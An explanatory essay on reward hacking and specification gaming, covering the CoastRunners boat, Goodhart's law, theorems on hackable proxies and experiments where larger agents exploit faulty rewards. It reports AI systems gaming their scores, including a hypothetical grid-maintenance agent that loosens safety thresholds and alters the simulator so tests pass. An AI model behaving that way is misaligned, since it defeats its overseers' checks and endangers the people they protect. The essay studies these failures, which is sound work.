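# Risks from AI that follows the letter of its reward and misses the spirit, in healthcare, finance and the military

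## What it means to satisfy a reward and miss its purpose

Reward hacking, also called specification gaming, occurs when an artificial intelligence (AI) system earns a high score while defeating the score's purpose. People do it too. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a student who copies the right answers to a homework assignment instead of learning the material. An AI system can search for such shortcuts far more persistently than a student can, and the damage they do depends greatly on where the system is used.

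Most of the vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, a kind of training in which behaviour that earns more reward becomes more likely. A reward function is the rule that sets this reward, giving the system a number for what it does. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu et al., 2026), a collection of anecdotes about surprising AI behaviour, describes a cleaning robot that gains reward as it brings a mug closer to the sink and loses reward if it breaks the mug. Over many attempts the robot settles on a policy, its rule for choosing an action in each situation. The intended objective is what its owners want, a clean house with everything in its place. No sensor measures that, so the designers score a proxy, a measurable stand-in such as the amount of visible clutter. A robot can score well on this proxy by hiding things in the wrong cupboards.

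### The boat race

The best-known case comes from CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game. *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, OpenAI, December 2016) describes an agent that had learned to play it. (An agent is a system that takes a series of actions with little supervision between them.) Most people who play CoastRunners think the goal is to finish the course quickly, ahead of the other boats if possible. But the game gives points for hitting targets along the route, and none for progress round the course. OpenAI used the points as the reward function, assuming that a boat with a high score would have raced well.

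The agent found an isolated lagoon with three targets that reappeared a while after being knocked over. It kept turning in a large circle there, arriving each time just as the targets came back. It caught fire, hit other boats, went the wrong way along the track and never finished the race. Its score was on average 20 per cent higher than human players achieved, and higher than any boat could reach by completing the course normally.

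That last detail matters most because it shows that the agent had learned successfully by the only standard its training applied, under which circling beat racing. Krakovna and colleagues attribute the fault to the specification, not the learning algorithm. They treat the points for targets as a shaping reward, which is a partial reward given along the way to make a long task easier to learn. Shaping is safe if designers make the shaping rewards sum to zero over any loop back to the starting point. In CoastRunners the targets came back, so the agent could keep earning points by circling. Dharna and colleagues add that the agent would probably never have learned to circle if the targets had been in slightly different places or there had been no lagoon. Nobody could therefore have found the flaw by reading the reward function alone.

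In *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear*, Clark (2025) recalls that Amodei loved the boat and said of it, "It explains the safety problem". Clark now sees no difference between the boat and a language model whose training rewards something that merely correlates with being helpful. That claim goes further than the boat example alone can support, because the boat's agent had only a score to go on, while a language model has absorbed a vast amount of text about what people want.

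### Why designers use proxies

Rewarding only the final result, such as finishing the race, is an obvious fix that fails in many tasks because it would leave the system with nothing to learn from. Dharna and colleagues describe NetHack, a dungeon game in which the player must fetch an amulet from the bottom of a maze and carry it back to the surface. A computer can easily detect success, but an untrained agent almost never succeeds, so a reward for success alone gives the agent no information about which moves were good. Researchers therefore commonly train on the game's running score, which rises when the player kills monsters, collects gold or goes deeper. In a 2021 competition, many of the high-scoring agents stayed in the early levels to kill monsters and made no progress towards the amulet.

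Other goals, such as a suitably polite tone, are hard to describe exactly. Even stacking two toy bricks is harder to describe than it looks. Krakovna and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers wanted a robot arm to place a red Lego block on top of a blue one, and rewarded the height of the red block's bottom face. The arm flipped the red block over instead. A fuller description would also require the red block's top face to be above its bottom face, and its bottom face to line up with the top of the blue block, but it is easy to forget one of these conditions.

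*Key Concepts in AI Safety* (Rudner and Toner, 2021), a briefing for policymakers, argues that the usual methods of machine learning force designers to specify a simplified version, or proxy, of what they want, and that good proxies are harder to find for more complex tasks. Many proxies are still good enough. Predicting the next word of a text, for example, is a proxy for giving sensible answers, and Rudner and Toner consider it powerful, though imperfect. Using a proxy is not in itself a mistake, but problems arise when a system is strongly optimized for it.

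Economists had already met this problem with people. In the early 1970s central banks began to steer by monetary targets. They wanted to control inflation, and as a more manageable stand-in each bank tended to pick the measure of the money supply that had until then moved most steadily with incomes. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down, apparently worst for the measures the banks had picked. At a conference in Sydney that year the British economist Charles Goodhart made the remark now known as Goodhart's law, that any statistical pattern "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". In *Goodhart’s law* (2018), he calls it a humorous, throwaway line based on limited observation and no deeper analysis. The version most people now quote, which the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern gave in 1997, is that a measure stops being a good measure once it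 becomes a target.

Goodhart was describing people who change their behaviour when an authority uses a number to guide its decisions. No such people were involved in the boat-racing example, where optimisation pressure broke the link between points and racing. Optimisation pressure is how hard a system searches for higher scores, whether through more training, more capability or more attempts. Krakovna and colleagues argue that when a specification is slightly wrong, a very good learning algorithm may find an intricate exploit that a poorer one would miss, and the poorer algorithm may then end up closer to what its designers wanted.

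### What reward hacking is not

AI systems also do harm in other ways, such as through plain error, and it is important to distinguish these from reward hacking because the remedies differ. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, a Google DeepMind paper (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), describes a hypothetical agent that runs a power grid, does not know that a transmission line needs maintenance, overloads it and causes a blackout. The agent gains no reward from the blackout, and better information would have prevented it. The paper therefore lists improved capability among the remedies for mistakes. But improving capability can make reward hacking worse, because a more capable system finds more exploits.

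Shah and colleagues define misuse as a user deliberately telling an AI system to cause harm, against the developer's wishes. A trader who instructs a system to deceive customers has misused it. If the trader wanted honest profit but asked only for profit, and the system deceived customers because that was profitable, that is reward hacking.

Reward hacking is hard to tell apart from goal misgeneralisation, in which a system learns the wrong goal from a correct reward. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on CoinRun, a game in which the only reward is 10 for reaching a coin. This reward exactly matched the intended goal of getting the coin. In training, however, the coin always stood at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers put it somewhere else, the agents generally ignored it and ran on to the end,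 because they had learned to go right.

The two failures can be distinguished by their scores. The boat scored very well while racing badly, whereas the CoinRun agents scored badly on a sound reward function once the coin had moved. The failures also need different fixes. Placing the coin at random in 2 per cent of the training levels greatly improved the CoinRun agents, but more varied training would not have helped the boat as long as circling earned the most reward. One system can have both faults, a possibility that *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) raises.

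### What makes a setting high-stakes

Whether reward hacking does harm depends on the setting, and a clear case of it may do none. Under one formal definition, a proxy is hackable if it ranks at least one pair of policies in the opposite order to the intended objective. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) notes that this leaves open whether the resulting policy is beneficial, harmful or catastrophic.

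The failure in CoastRunners was easy to notice and did little harm. Anyone watching could see the boat circling, and the researchers could restart the game after every fire. The result of the race didn't affect anyone outside the project, and no rival stood to gain by luring boats into the lagoon. A hypothetical hospital ward shows what happens when these conditions no longer hold.

Suppose a hospital uses an AI system to plan discharges from a ward and scores it on average length of stay. The hospital wants patients to recover and go home without needless delay, and it measures each stay by counting the nights a patient is registered at midnight. The system finds that closing a patient's file at 11:50 p.m. instead of the next morning cuts the recorded stay by one night, although the patient sleeps in the same bed and leaves at the same hour. The hospital's statistics are now wrong, but no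 patient is worse off.

Now suppose that closing the file also stops the night's observations and medicines. Most patients sleep through it. One bleeds internally and dies before morning. The hospital can correct the software the next day, and that is all it can correct. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, ran a simulation that isolates the effect of harm that nobody can undo. Their agent earned reward by chopping trees, and trees grew back faster the more of them were standing. As it got better at chopping, the agent usually cleared the lot, went through a long stretch of almost no reward, and then learned to leave enough standing. When the researchers set the minimum regrowth rate to zero, the agent still cleared the trees, and recovery was impossible. (The fault there was a wrong goal and not a wrong reward, but the trees are gone either way.)

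Recovery also depends on someone learning of the harm. Suppose closing the file cancels a blood test, and the infection the test would have caught is found three weeks later at a different hospital, whose records never reach the ward. The ward's score stays excellent, and training keeps making early closure more likely. Rudner and Toner worry more about such slow failures than about spectacular ones, which engineers usually notice well before deployment. They cite a tool that Amazon built to rate job applicants. It learned from the résumés of people the company had already hired, and it marked down résumés with phrases such as "women's chess club captain". Engineers discovered this after several months. It is unclear how much Amazon used the tool.

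The patients on the ward never agreed to the use of this system. A player who dislikes how the boat drives can switch off the game, but a sleeping patient does not know that the file has closed and cannot ask for a different system. Meanwhile, the managers who chose length of stay as the score see their figures improve. This is a practical problem as well as a moral one, because people who choose a tool and suffer its failures tend to drop it quickly. The ward loses that check when one group chooses the score and another is harmed by the loophole.

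People can also learn how the system behaves and exploit it. Suppose an insurer pays the hospital by the night, and the insurer's staff notice that the system closes files early whenever the notes mention a relative at home. The staff then have an incentive to make sure the notes mention one, and early closures that used to be occasional accidents start happening to the patients who cost the insurer most. *Goodhart's Law and Machine Learning* (Hennessy and Goodhart, 2023) analyzes this kind of gaming for prediction models whose workings are public. Each person in the analysis alters the data as long as the benefit exceeds the cost, and has the strongest incentive to alter the data that the prediction weighs most heavily. If the cost of altering a figure rises with the square of the change, doubling the figure's weight doubles the manipulation and quadruples the error it adds to the prediction.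 A statistician who knows the cost of manipulation can correct for it in advance, but the ward's managers can't because they don't know that the insurer is doing anything.

Hospitals, markets and battlefields can each have all four of these features, so it matters whether anyone can close the loophole itself. One view is that nobody can, because any imperfect measure fails under enough optimisation pressure. This claim has mathematical support, and *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) adds to the case by setting out several distinct kinds of failure. Others blame the objective rather than the pressure, and expect better-designed rewards to direct the same search power towards the intended goal. Others expect the problem to shrink as models come to understand what people mean, although Dharna and colleagues find that recent large models still game their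 objectives.

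## The view that any imperfect measure fails when pushed hard enough

Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish four ways pressure can break the link between a proxy and a goal: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial Goodhart. *Embedded Agency* (2019) explains regressional Goodhart with a team that picks basketball players on height alone. Height and skill are only loosely correlated, so the tallest candidates are usually not the best players. Extremal Goodhart occurs when the search goes beyond the range where the correlation held. Height helps among ordinary candidates, but the tallest people alive often have a growth disorder that makes running difficult.

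Causal Goodhart concerns proxies that are correlated with the goal but don't cause it. *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) explains that changing such a proxy may do nothing for the goal. For example, a coach who gives every player thick-soled shoes makes the team taller but doesn't improve its play. If candidates learn that the coach selects for height and buy the shoes themselves, the failure is adversarial, because they are gaming the proxy for their own ends.

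The claim that *every* imperfect measure fails rests mainly on regressional and extremal Goodhart, which can both occur even when there is no adversary and nobody mistakes a correlation for a cause.

### The best of a thousand options

Suppose a system picks the highest-scoring of 1,000 options. Each option has a true value, which nobody can see, and a score, which is the true value plus an error. The true values and errors are independent draws from the standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The scores then have a variance of 2 and a standard deviation of about 1.41. The largest of 1,000 standard normal draws averages about 3.24, so the highest score averages 1.41 times that, or about 4.6. True value and error contribute equally to the spread of the scores, so on average each makes up half of any given score, and the winning option's true value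 averages only about 2.3.

The score is therefore twice the winner's true value, and the system misses the best option on the list, which is worth about 3.24. Still, 2.3 is much better than the average of 0 from a random choice, and a longer search improves the result. With a million options, the winning score rises to about 6.9 and the true value to about 3.4. Anyone who knows the two variances can also correct the exaggeration by halving the score, which is why *Embedded Agency* considers regressional Goodhart the easiest kind to beat. On these assumptions the view is false, because pushing the measure harder still leads to better choices even though half of its variation is noise.

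This result changes with the shape of the error distribution. Normal errors thin out very quickly, and one above 6 comes up about once in a billion draws. If the errors instead come from a Cauchy distribution, which also has a single central hump but much fatter tails, an error above 100 comes up about once in 300 draws. With the true values unchanged, the best-scoring of 1,000 options now typically scores about 460, but its expected true value is about 0.006. It won because of a freak error, which carries almost no information about true value. Choosing the better-scoring of just two options would give an average true value of about 0.24, so nearly all of the extra search did harm.

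Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso prove a general version in *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024). A distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of a very large value shrinks more slowly than any exponential curve. They consider only the options that score above a threshold, and examine what happens as the threshold rises. If the score's error is heavy-tailed and the true value has a much thinner tail, the expected true value of these options falls back to the average of all options (the proof needs a slightly stronger condition on the error's tail). If the error has a sufficiently light tail and is independent of the true value, and the true value has no ceiling, the expected true value grows without limit.

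In the heavy-tailed case, the search ends up useless but not harmful. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, call this the weak form of Goodhart's law and use "strong" for cases where over-optimising the measure damages the goal. They too prove that the outcome depends on the tail of the discrepancy between goal and measure.

Heavy tails can also defeat a common safeguard. Developers who train a language model on a learned reward usually add a penalty for straying from the original model. Kwa and colleagues show how a system could keep this penalty small and still exploit errors in the reward. It behaves like the original model almost all the time, so the penalty stays close to zero, but very occasionally it produces an output with an enormous, mistaken score. These rare outputs can raise its average score without limit while the true value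 stays the same.

Kwa and colleagues tested whether real reward models have such tails, using two open models with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters. They scored 30,000 strings of random text with each, and used the larger one to score 16,000 texts from a chat model. The scores looked light-tailed apart from one ambiguous case. They also searched deliberately for strings with extreme scores, but the ones they found were too improbable, and their scores too modest, for a system to gain much from them. This is evidence against the view for those two models, but it doesn't settle the question for later ones, since heavy tails are common in real-world data. The theory's reassuring result for light tails also requires the error to be independent of the true value, which Kwa and colleagues think is probably untrue in practice.

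### Why no proxy is safe over every policy

A list of options with random errors is a crude picture of a reward function, which somebody designs. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, asked whether a careful designer could find a proxy that is safe to push as hard as one likes. Theirs is the definition that calls a proxy hackable if it ranks some pair of policies in the wrong order. In symbols, where J(π) is the total reward that a policy π can expect, some π and π′ satisfy

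J_proxy(π) < J_proxy(π′) and J_true(π) > J_true(π′).

If no such pair exists, the proxy is unhackable, and no improvement in the score can ever make things worse.

"Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking" gives the example of a robot that cleans a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. Suppose the owner rewards only the attic. Cleaning just the attic then scores higher on this proxy than cleaning the other two rooms, but leaves one clean room instead of two, so the proxy is hackable. If the owner rewards the attic and the bedroom, the proxy never ranks a worse policy above a better one, as long as every policy is a fixed list of rooms. Roughly, a designer can leave things out without making the proxy hackable if together they matter no more than any single thing that stays in.

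The second proxy stops being safe once the robot can act at random. A robot that cleans the attic and the kitchen nine times in ten, and otherwise does nothing, averages 0.9 on the proxy and 1.8 on the true reward. A robot that always cleans just the attic scores 1 on both, so the proxy ranks it higher even though its true reward is lower.

Skalse and colleagues prove that, over the set of all stochastic policies, every proxy can be hacked except in trivial cases. Stochastic policies are those that may choose their actions at random. The exceptions are when the proxy ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, or when one of the two rewards gives every policy the same score.

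The simplest version of the proof mixes the best policy with the worst. Suppose a proxy and a true reward never disagree about which of two policies is better. Then some policy is best on both and some policy is worst on both, and the rewards can be rescaled so that the best scores 1 and the worst scores 0. Take any other policy, and say that it scores 0.6 on the proxy and 0.4 on the true reward. A policy that tosses a fair coin at the start, then follows the best policy on heads and the worst on tails, has an expected score of 0.5 on both. It therefore scores lower than the other policy on the proxy but higher on the true reward, which contradicts the assumption that the two never disagree. To avoid this contradiction, every policy must have the same score on both, in which case the proxy does not simplify the true reward.

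This version needs a policy that stores the result of the coin toss. For policies that respond only to the current situation, Skalse and colleagues reach the same conclusion by a geometric argument. The conclusion still holds when only policies that score close to the maximum on the proxy are considered, or only those that are almost free of randomness. But if the policies are limited to a finite list, a non-trivial unhackable proxy always exists.

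The result applies to rewards that a system learns from human feedback and to those that engineers write by hand. It also weakens the case for thinking that a reward is safe because its task is narrow. A score for planning hospital discharges is a proxy for everything the hospital cares about, so it is hackable. Skalse and colleagues conclude that developers must limit the available policies, limit the optimisation, or do something other than maximise a reward.

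But the theorem applies so widely because a proxy counts as hackable if it reverses the ranking of a single pair of policies among infinitely many, and training may never come near that pair. In the cleaning example, a robot that maximises the hackable proxy for attic and bedroom cleans both, so the owner gets at least two clean rooms out of three. Skalse and colleagues say their definition is arguably too strict, because it counts even harmless reversals, such as the remote possibility that a dishwashing agent could have solved climate change at the cost of some dishes. They add that "hackability is far from a guarantee of hacking".

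Laidlaw and colleagues proposed a less strict definition, which *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) restates. A proxy that correlates with the true reward under some reference policy is hackable only if the policy that maximises the proxy earns less true reward than the reference policy does. If the reference is a robot that mostly stands idle, the two-room proxy is clearly not hackable by this definition.

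### How a scarce resource turns an omission into harm

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, give a reason to expect harm from the maximising itself. In their model, a person cares about several attributes of the world, and the proxy includes only some of them. All the attributes draw on limited resources, so nobody can raise them all indefinitely. As long as an omitted attribute is above its minimum, the system can lower it a little, spend the freed resources on an attribute the proxy includes, and score higher. So if the process settles anywhere, it settles with every omitted attribute at its minimum.

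Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate this with a system that recommends content online. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. Overall value is the sum of the four, and users' limited attention means that their squares cannot add up to more than 100. Suppose revenue and engagement start at 1 and diversity and well-being at 7, for a total of 16, and the designers reward only revenue and engagement. The total rises at first, and reaches its maximum of 20 if all four attributes meet at 5. But the proxy, the sum of revenue and engagement, is then only 10, and it can keep rising until those two are each about 7.1 and the other two have fallen to 0. The total is then 14.1, lower than at the start, while the proxy has risen from 2 to 14.1. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell find that rewarding any two of the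 attributes eventually leads to a loss in overall value.

The loss in this example has a limit because nothing falls below 0. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that such a loss can grow without limit under two conditions. The first is that pushing the world too far in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable, which typically holds if each attribute brings smaller gains, relative to the resources it uses, the more of it there is. The second is that some omitted attribute can fall low enough. Patient safety is plausibly such an attribute, since it can get very bad while a score that counts only patients treated keeps rising. The argument is weaker if the omitted attributes cannot fall far or do not compete with the scored ones. It also assumes that the proxy stays fixed and that the system optimises it completely.

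A proxy can include everything that matters and still fail badly because one number is wrong. Van Roy (2025), in the lecture notes *Reward Learning*, describes a task with a starting state, a halfway state and a goal. The starting state gives a reward of 0, each step in the halfway state gives −1, and reaching the goal gives a large reward. The agent then returns to the start, where it usually waits a long time before it can move on. If the goal is worth 200 and the wait averages 100 steps, an agent that keeps going round earns about 1.95 a step. Suppose the designer, knowing that the halfway state leads somewhere good, gives it a reward of 10 instead of −1, an error of about 5 per cent of the largest reward. On the proxy, staying in the halfway state now earns 10 a step, while going round earns about 2. The agent therefore stays there permanently, and its true reward is −1 a step, the lowest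 any policy can get.

Van Roy recounts a similar outcome in an experiment with the video game Montezuma's Revenge. Researchers trained an agent on a reward they had inferred from people's choices between short clips of play. To reach a key, the player must first climb a ladder. People preferred clips that showed progress towards the key, and the agent ended up stalling at the top of the ladder.

### What happened as agents grew more capable

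In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022), Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt ran an early systematic test of whether stronger agents do worse with a faulty reward. They trained agents in four simulations on nine faulty proxy rewards and scored them separately on the true reward.

In the traffic simulation, the agent controlled some of the cars on a road where the others behaved like human drivers. In the pandemic simulation, it set social-distancing rules at one of five levels for a population modelled on Austin, Texas. Each day it saw test results but not the true number of infections, and could tighten, loosen or keep the rules. The third simulation was Riverraid, an Atari game in which a plane flies along a river and shoots at enemies. In the fourth, the agent read the blood glucose of a simulated patient with type 1 diabetes every five minutes and decided how much insulin to give.

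The proxies had three kinds of fault. Misweighting means rewarding the right things in the wrong proportions. An ontological fault means using a different quantity to stand for the same idea, such as rewarding high average speed when the goal is short commutes. A fault of scope means measuring over too small an area or too short a time. For example, rewarding speeds only on the highway can push congestion onto local streets. The table shows how the true reward changed as Pan and colleagues made the agents' neural networks larger, by a factor of between a hundred and ten thousand.

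| Simulation | Fault in the proxy | Kind of fault | True reward fell | Fall was abrupt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Penalty for acceleration too small | Misweighting | No | No |
| Traffic | Penalty for lane changes too small | Misweighting | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Average speed in place of commute time | Ontological | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Speed measured only near the merge | Scope | Yes | Yes |
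| Pandemic | Health costs weighted too lightly | Misweighting | No | No |
| Pandemic | Political cost ignored | Ontological | Yes | Yes |
| Riverraid | Smooth movement weighted too lightly | Misweighting | No | No |
| Riverraid | Penalty for shooting added | Ontological | No | No |
| Glucose | Health risk in place of cost | Ontological | Yes | No |

True reward fell in five of the nine cases, and in four of them it fell suddenly at a particular network size. The clearest case involved cars merging onto a highway. The designers wanted short commutes but rewarded high average speed. Smaller networks learned to merge, which slowed the other traffic slightly. Larger networks stopped the car on the ramp. Average speed rose because the cars on the highway, which far outnumbered the stopped one, no longer had to brake. Average commute time also rose sharply, because the people in the stopped car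 never arrived. Pan and colleagues call such a change a phase transition. An engineer who had tested only the smaller networks would have had little warning of it.

Forms of optimisation pressure other than network size also did damage. Finer control over acceleration lowered the true reward in the traffic task, and more testing for infection lowered it slightly in the pandemic task. In Riverraid, larger networks did no harm with the smoothness proxy, but longer training first raised the true reward and then lowered it. Most of the proxies were not obviously bad, because they had a strong positive correlation with the true reward that weakened during training but stayed high. Pan and colleagues also tried to detect bad policies automatically, by comparing their actions with those of a smaller network that people had checked. Each detector performed close to chance on at least one of the tasks.

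Whether the two health simulations show a failure depends on whose objective counts as the true one. The large pandemic networks imposed restrictions earlier than the small ones, which kept both intensive-care use and the average level of restrictions low. Their true reward fell only because it included the political damage from restricting people before they could see an outbreak. The large glucose networks gave more insulin and reduced the patient's risk, which a patient with generous insurance might call a success. Pan and colleagues count it as a failure from the point of view of a poorer patient who wants the cheapest treatment, because the extra insulin, at $0.32 a unit, cost more than it saved in emergency visits at $1,350 each.

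The traffic experiments therefore produced the clearest harm and three of the four abrupt falls. The experiments show that a faulty proxy can work well for weak agents and then suddenly fail for stronger ones, which is the most worrying part of the view. They don't show that every faulty proxy fails, since four of the nine did no harm at any network size. All of these agents learned from a score alone, with no other information about what drivers or patients want.

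### From hackable to catastrophic

None of these results shows that a failure would be a disaster. Skalse and colleagues wrote in 2022 that nobody had yet rigorously established the argument that even a slightly wrong reward could be catastrophic. *Extinction Risks from AI* (2024) found that several leading papers on Goodhart's law did not directly address which models would be informative about failures on the largest scale.

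*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) studies objectives that reward outcomes regardless of how the agent brings them about. Such an objective lets a designer reward a cure for cancer without knowing how to find one, but it also places no limit on the means the agent uses. Suppose an electricity company has a coding agent maintain the software that runs its grid, and scores it on the number of outages and on whether the code passes simulated safety tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns triggered when a sensor reading crosses a safety threshold. A very capable agent loosens the thresholds, then alters the simulator so that the code still passes. Its score improves, but the risk of a catastrophic blackout grows. An incompetent agent could not have done this, because the company would have rejected its changes to the code.

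The company can close either loophole once it knows about it, but Marklund and colleagues argue that there are too many possible failures to list in advance. In their analysis, the designer must convey at least D/p bits of information about what people want to keep a fully capable agent above a safety threshold. D is larger when safe outcomes are rarer. p is the chance that a capable agent could bring about the easiest outcome to reach if it tried, averaged over the environments it might face. The designer needs more information when p is small because many safe outcomes may turn out to be unattainable, so the agent needs alternatives. If only one safe outcome in a million is attainable, the designer has to identify about a million of them. For the coding agent, Marklund and colleagues suggest that describing one outcome might take terabytes and that the designer might need to describe millions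 or billions of outcomes.

The following numbers are illustrative, not measured, and the conclusion depends on them. If the safety threshold is 0.5 on a scale with a maximum of 1, pursuing an unrelated goal would yield about 0.001, and p is one in a million, then D is about 4 bits and the bound is about 4 million bits. That is half a megabyte, less than many photographs take up. The theorem gives only a minimum, so half a megabyte might not be enough, but with these numbers the theorem would not show that safety is unattainable.

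The basic theorem also assumes that the value of one outcome is no guide to the value of any other. A designer who ruled out a blackout in one city would have given the agent no information about a blackout in another. Marklund and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and prove a second version, in which the agent can generalise perfectly within a group of similar outcomes but not at all between groups. They argue that the bound could remain just as prohibitive. Human preferences surely have more structure than that, and a system that had already learned the structure would need much less information from the designer. The central question is how much less, and the theorem leaves it open.

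In November 2026 the same three researchers turned to what should count as a catastrophe. Besides objecting that hackability alone leaves the severity of the outcome open, *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* finds fault with the definition by Laidlaw and colleagues, because a single reference policy cannot separate a result just below it from one far below it. The paper uses two reference points instead. Baseline value is what happens if nobody deploys the agent. Orthogonal value is the value of a course of events that has no relation to human preferences. In the building game Minecraft, baseline value might be a city that a player has spent years on and continues to improve, and orthogonal value a world of randomly scattered blocks. Performance V is catastrophic to degree η, a number between 0 and 1, if

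V ≤ η × (orthogonal value) + (1 − η) × (baseline value).

In a small worked example, the baseline value is about 7.8 and the orthogonal value is 0, so an agent that achieves 3.9 has destroyed half of the value people had to lose. A robot that knocks over a vase falls slightly below the baseline, while the cleaning robot that skips the kitchen does not fall below it, even though its proxy is hackable.

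This gives researchers a scale for measuring the damage, but it doesn't prove that imperfect proxies lead to the bottom of that scale. The November paper also criticises a definition in an early version of the March paper. That definition set the lower reference point at the result of a highly competent agent pursuing a goal unrelated to human preferences. How bad that result would be depends on facts about the environment that are far from obvious.

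Marklund and colleagues also prove a more hopeful result, Goldilocks' Law. Under a mild condition, however little information the designer conveys, there is some proxy and some level of optimisation pressure at which the agent does better than it could with no information. So even on the theory most favourable to the view, an imperfect measure can be useful at the right pressure. The proof does not show how to find that level, and the abrupt falls that Pan and colleagues observed suggest that a developer who looks for it by trial and error could overshoot without warning. Both bounds on information also assume that the designer fixes the objective before the agent learns about its environment. Marklund and colleagues expect an agent to do better if the designer keeps updating the objective, but it is not yet known when that would be enough to avert a catastrophe.

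## The view that better-designed objectives can solve the problem

Defenders of this view can accept every theorem in the previous section. They reply that employers, schools and governments have always rewarded what they could measure while wanting something more, and that economists have learned a good deal about when this goes wrong and how to limit the damage.

### The folly of rewarding A

*On the folly of rewarding A, while hoping for B* (Kerr, 1995), an update of a 1975 essay, starts from the premise that most organisms find out which activities earn rewards and then do them, or at least pretend to, often neglecting everything else. Universities, for example, want good teaching but promote professors for their research. Kerr blames the reward system rather than the professors, which makes the problem look fixable, since whoever set the reward can change it.

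In the same decade the American psychologist Donald Campbell stated a broader rule, which social scientists now call Campbell's law. The more officials rely on a number to make decisions, the more people will corrupt the number, and the more it will distort the work it was meant to track. Goodhart's remark covers only the first of these effects. Campbell thought test scores could be a fair guide to a school as long as its teachers aimed at general competence. Once the scores became the aim, they would stop being a good guide and the teaching would get worse too.

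Mullainathan and Obermeyer (2021), in *On the Inequity of Predicting A While Hoping for B*, applied Kerr's point to prediction algorithms. Designers choose a label, the recorded quantity the algorithm learns to predict, and a badly chosen label does the same harm as a badly chosen bonus. Their examples come from healthcare, where one widely used algorithm predicted patients' costs instead of their needs. In a talk on that case, Mullainathan (2021) attributed the immediate fault to the label, since the algorithm had optimised the objective it was given. Another set of Mullainathan's slides, *Two Stories of Race and Algorithms*, contrasted it with an algorithm trained on patients' own pain scores, to show that the choice of label decides the outcome. The comparison supports the view that better objectives can solve the problem, because the remedy is to change the target rather than weaken the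 algorithm.

It is harder to notice that the target is wrong. Mullainathan and Obermeyer say this kind of bias is more difficult to detect than others, and *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* argues that cost would have passed the usual validity checks as a measure. Some management scholars also doubt Kerr's diagnosis. Boettger and Greer (1994), in *On the Wisdom of Rewarding A While Hoping for B*, point out that organisations often have to serve two contradictory goals, so a reward that looks foolish may be a sensible way to limit the pursuit of one of them. *On the folly of hoping for A* (2008) objects that later research on accounting and control came to treat measurement and pay as enough to produce the desired behaviour, and neglected the other means companies have.

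### Why a weak reward can be the best one

Economists have a precise account of when a bonus backfires. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, start from a dispute about paying teachers by their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder. Opponents expected them to drop curiosity, creative thinking and good writing in favour of the basic skills on the test. (In 1989 a geography teacher in Greenville, South Carolina, found a quicker method and passed pupils the answers.)

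In the model, a worker divides effort between a task the employer can measure and one the employer can't. The worker enjoys working up to a point, so they will do some of both tasks for a fixed wage. But effort on either task makes effort on the other more tiring. A bonus for the measured task therefore increases effort on it, partly by drawing effort away from the unmeasured one.

In an illustrative example, a teacher on a fixed wage spends 20 hours a week on basic skills and 20 on everything the test leaves out. Each unit of bonus paid per hour of basic skills adds two hours of basic skills and removes one hour of the rest. Pupils need both, so the value of the teaching is the hours spent on basic skills multiplied by the hours spent on the rest. The burden of the teacher's extra effort equals the square of the bonus.

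| Bonus per measured hour | Measured hours | Unmeasured hours | Value of teaching | Value minus cost of extra effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 20 | 400 | 400 |
| 3 | 26 | 17 | 442 | 433 |
| 5 | 30 | 15 | 450 | 425 |
| 10 | 40 | 10 | 400 | 300 |
| 20 | 60 | 0 | 0 | −400 |

A school that looked only at the test would think every increase in the bonus had worked. In fact the best bonus is about 3.3, and a bonus of 10 is worse than none. If measurement error is ignored, Holmstrom and Milgrom's formula for the best bonus is

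bonus = B₁ − B₂ × (C₁₂ / C₂₂).

B₁ and B₂ are the values of one more hour of measured and unmeasured work. The fraction is how much unmeasured work each extra measured hour displaces. It comes from the worker's costs, and here it is half an hour. At the best bonus, B₁ is about 16.7 and B₂ is about 26.7, and 16.7 minus half of 26.7 is about 3.3. If the worker dislikes risk, a noisy measure lowers the best bonus further.

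Sometimes it is best to pay no bonus. Holmstrom and Milgrom consider a builder who can spend attention on finishing a house on time, which the owner can measure, or on care and courtesy, which the owner can't. If both are equally tiring, even a tiny bonus for punctuality moves all of the builder's attention there. On a fixed wage, the builder has no reason to favour either and is willing to follow the owner's wishes. In this case the owner should pay a fixed wage even if the builder doesn't mind risk.

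An employer also has tools other than pay. One is to remove competing temptations. When performance is hard to measure, a rule against private business in working hours can replace a bonus. Another is to split the work, so that one person does the easily measured tasks under strong incentives and another does the rest under weak ones. AI developers can copy both, by blocking certain actions or by keeping the scored task separate from the system that makes the judgements. A third tool, ownership, transfers badly because an AI agent has no asset of its own to lose. Fast-food franchisees keep at least 90 per cent of their sales, while managers of company-owned branches typically get no explicit bonus. Franchisees can safely have the stronger incentive because they bear the loss if their restaurant becomes run-down.

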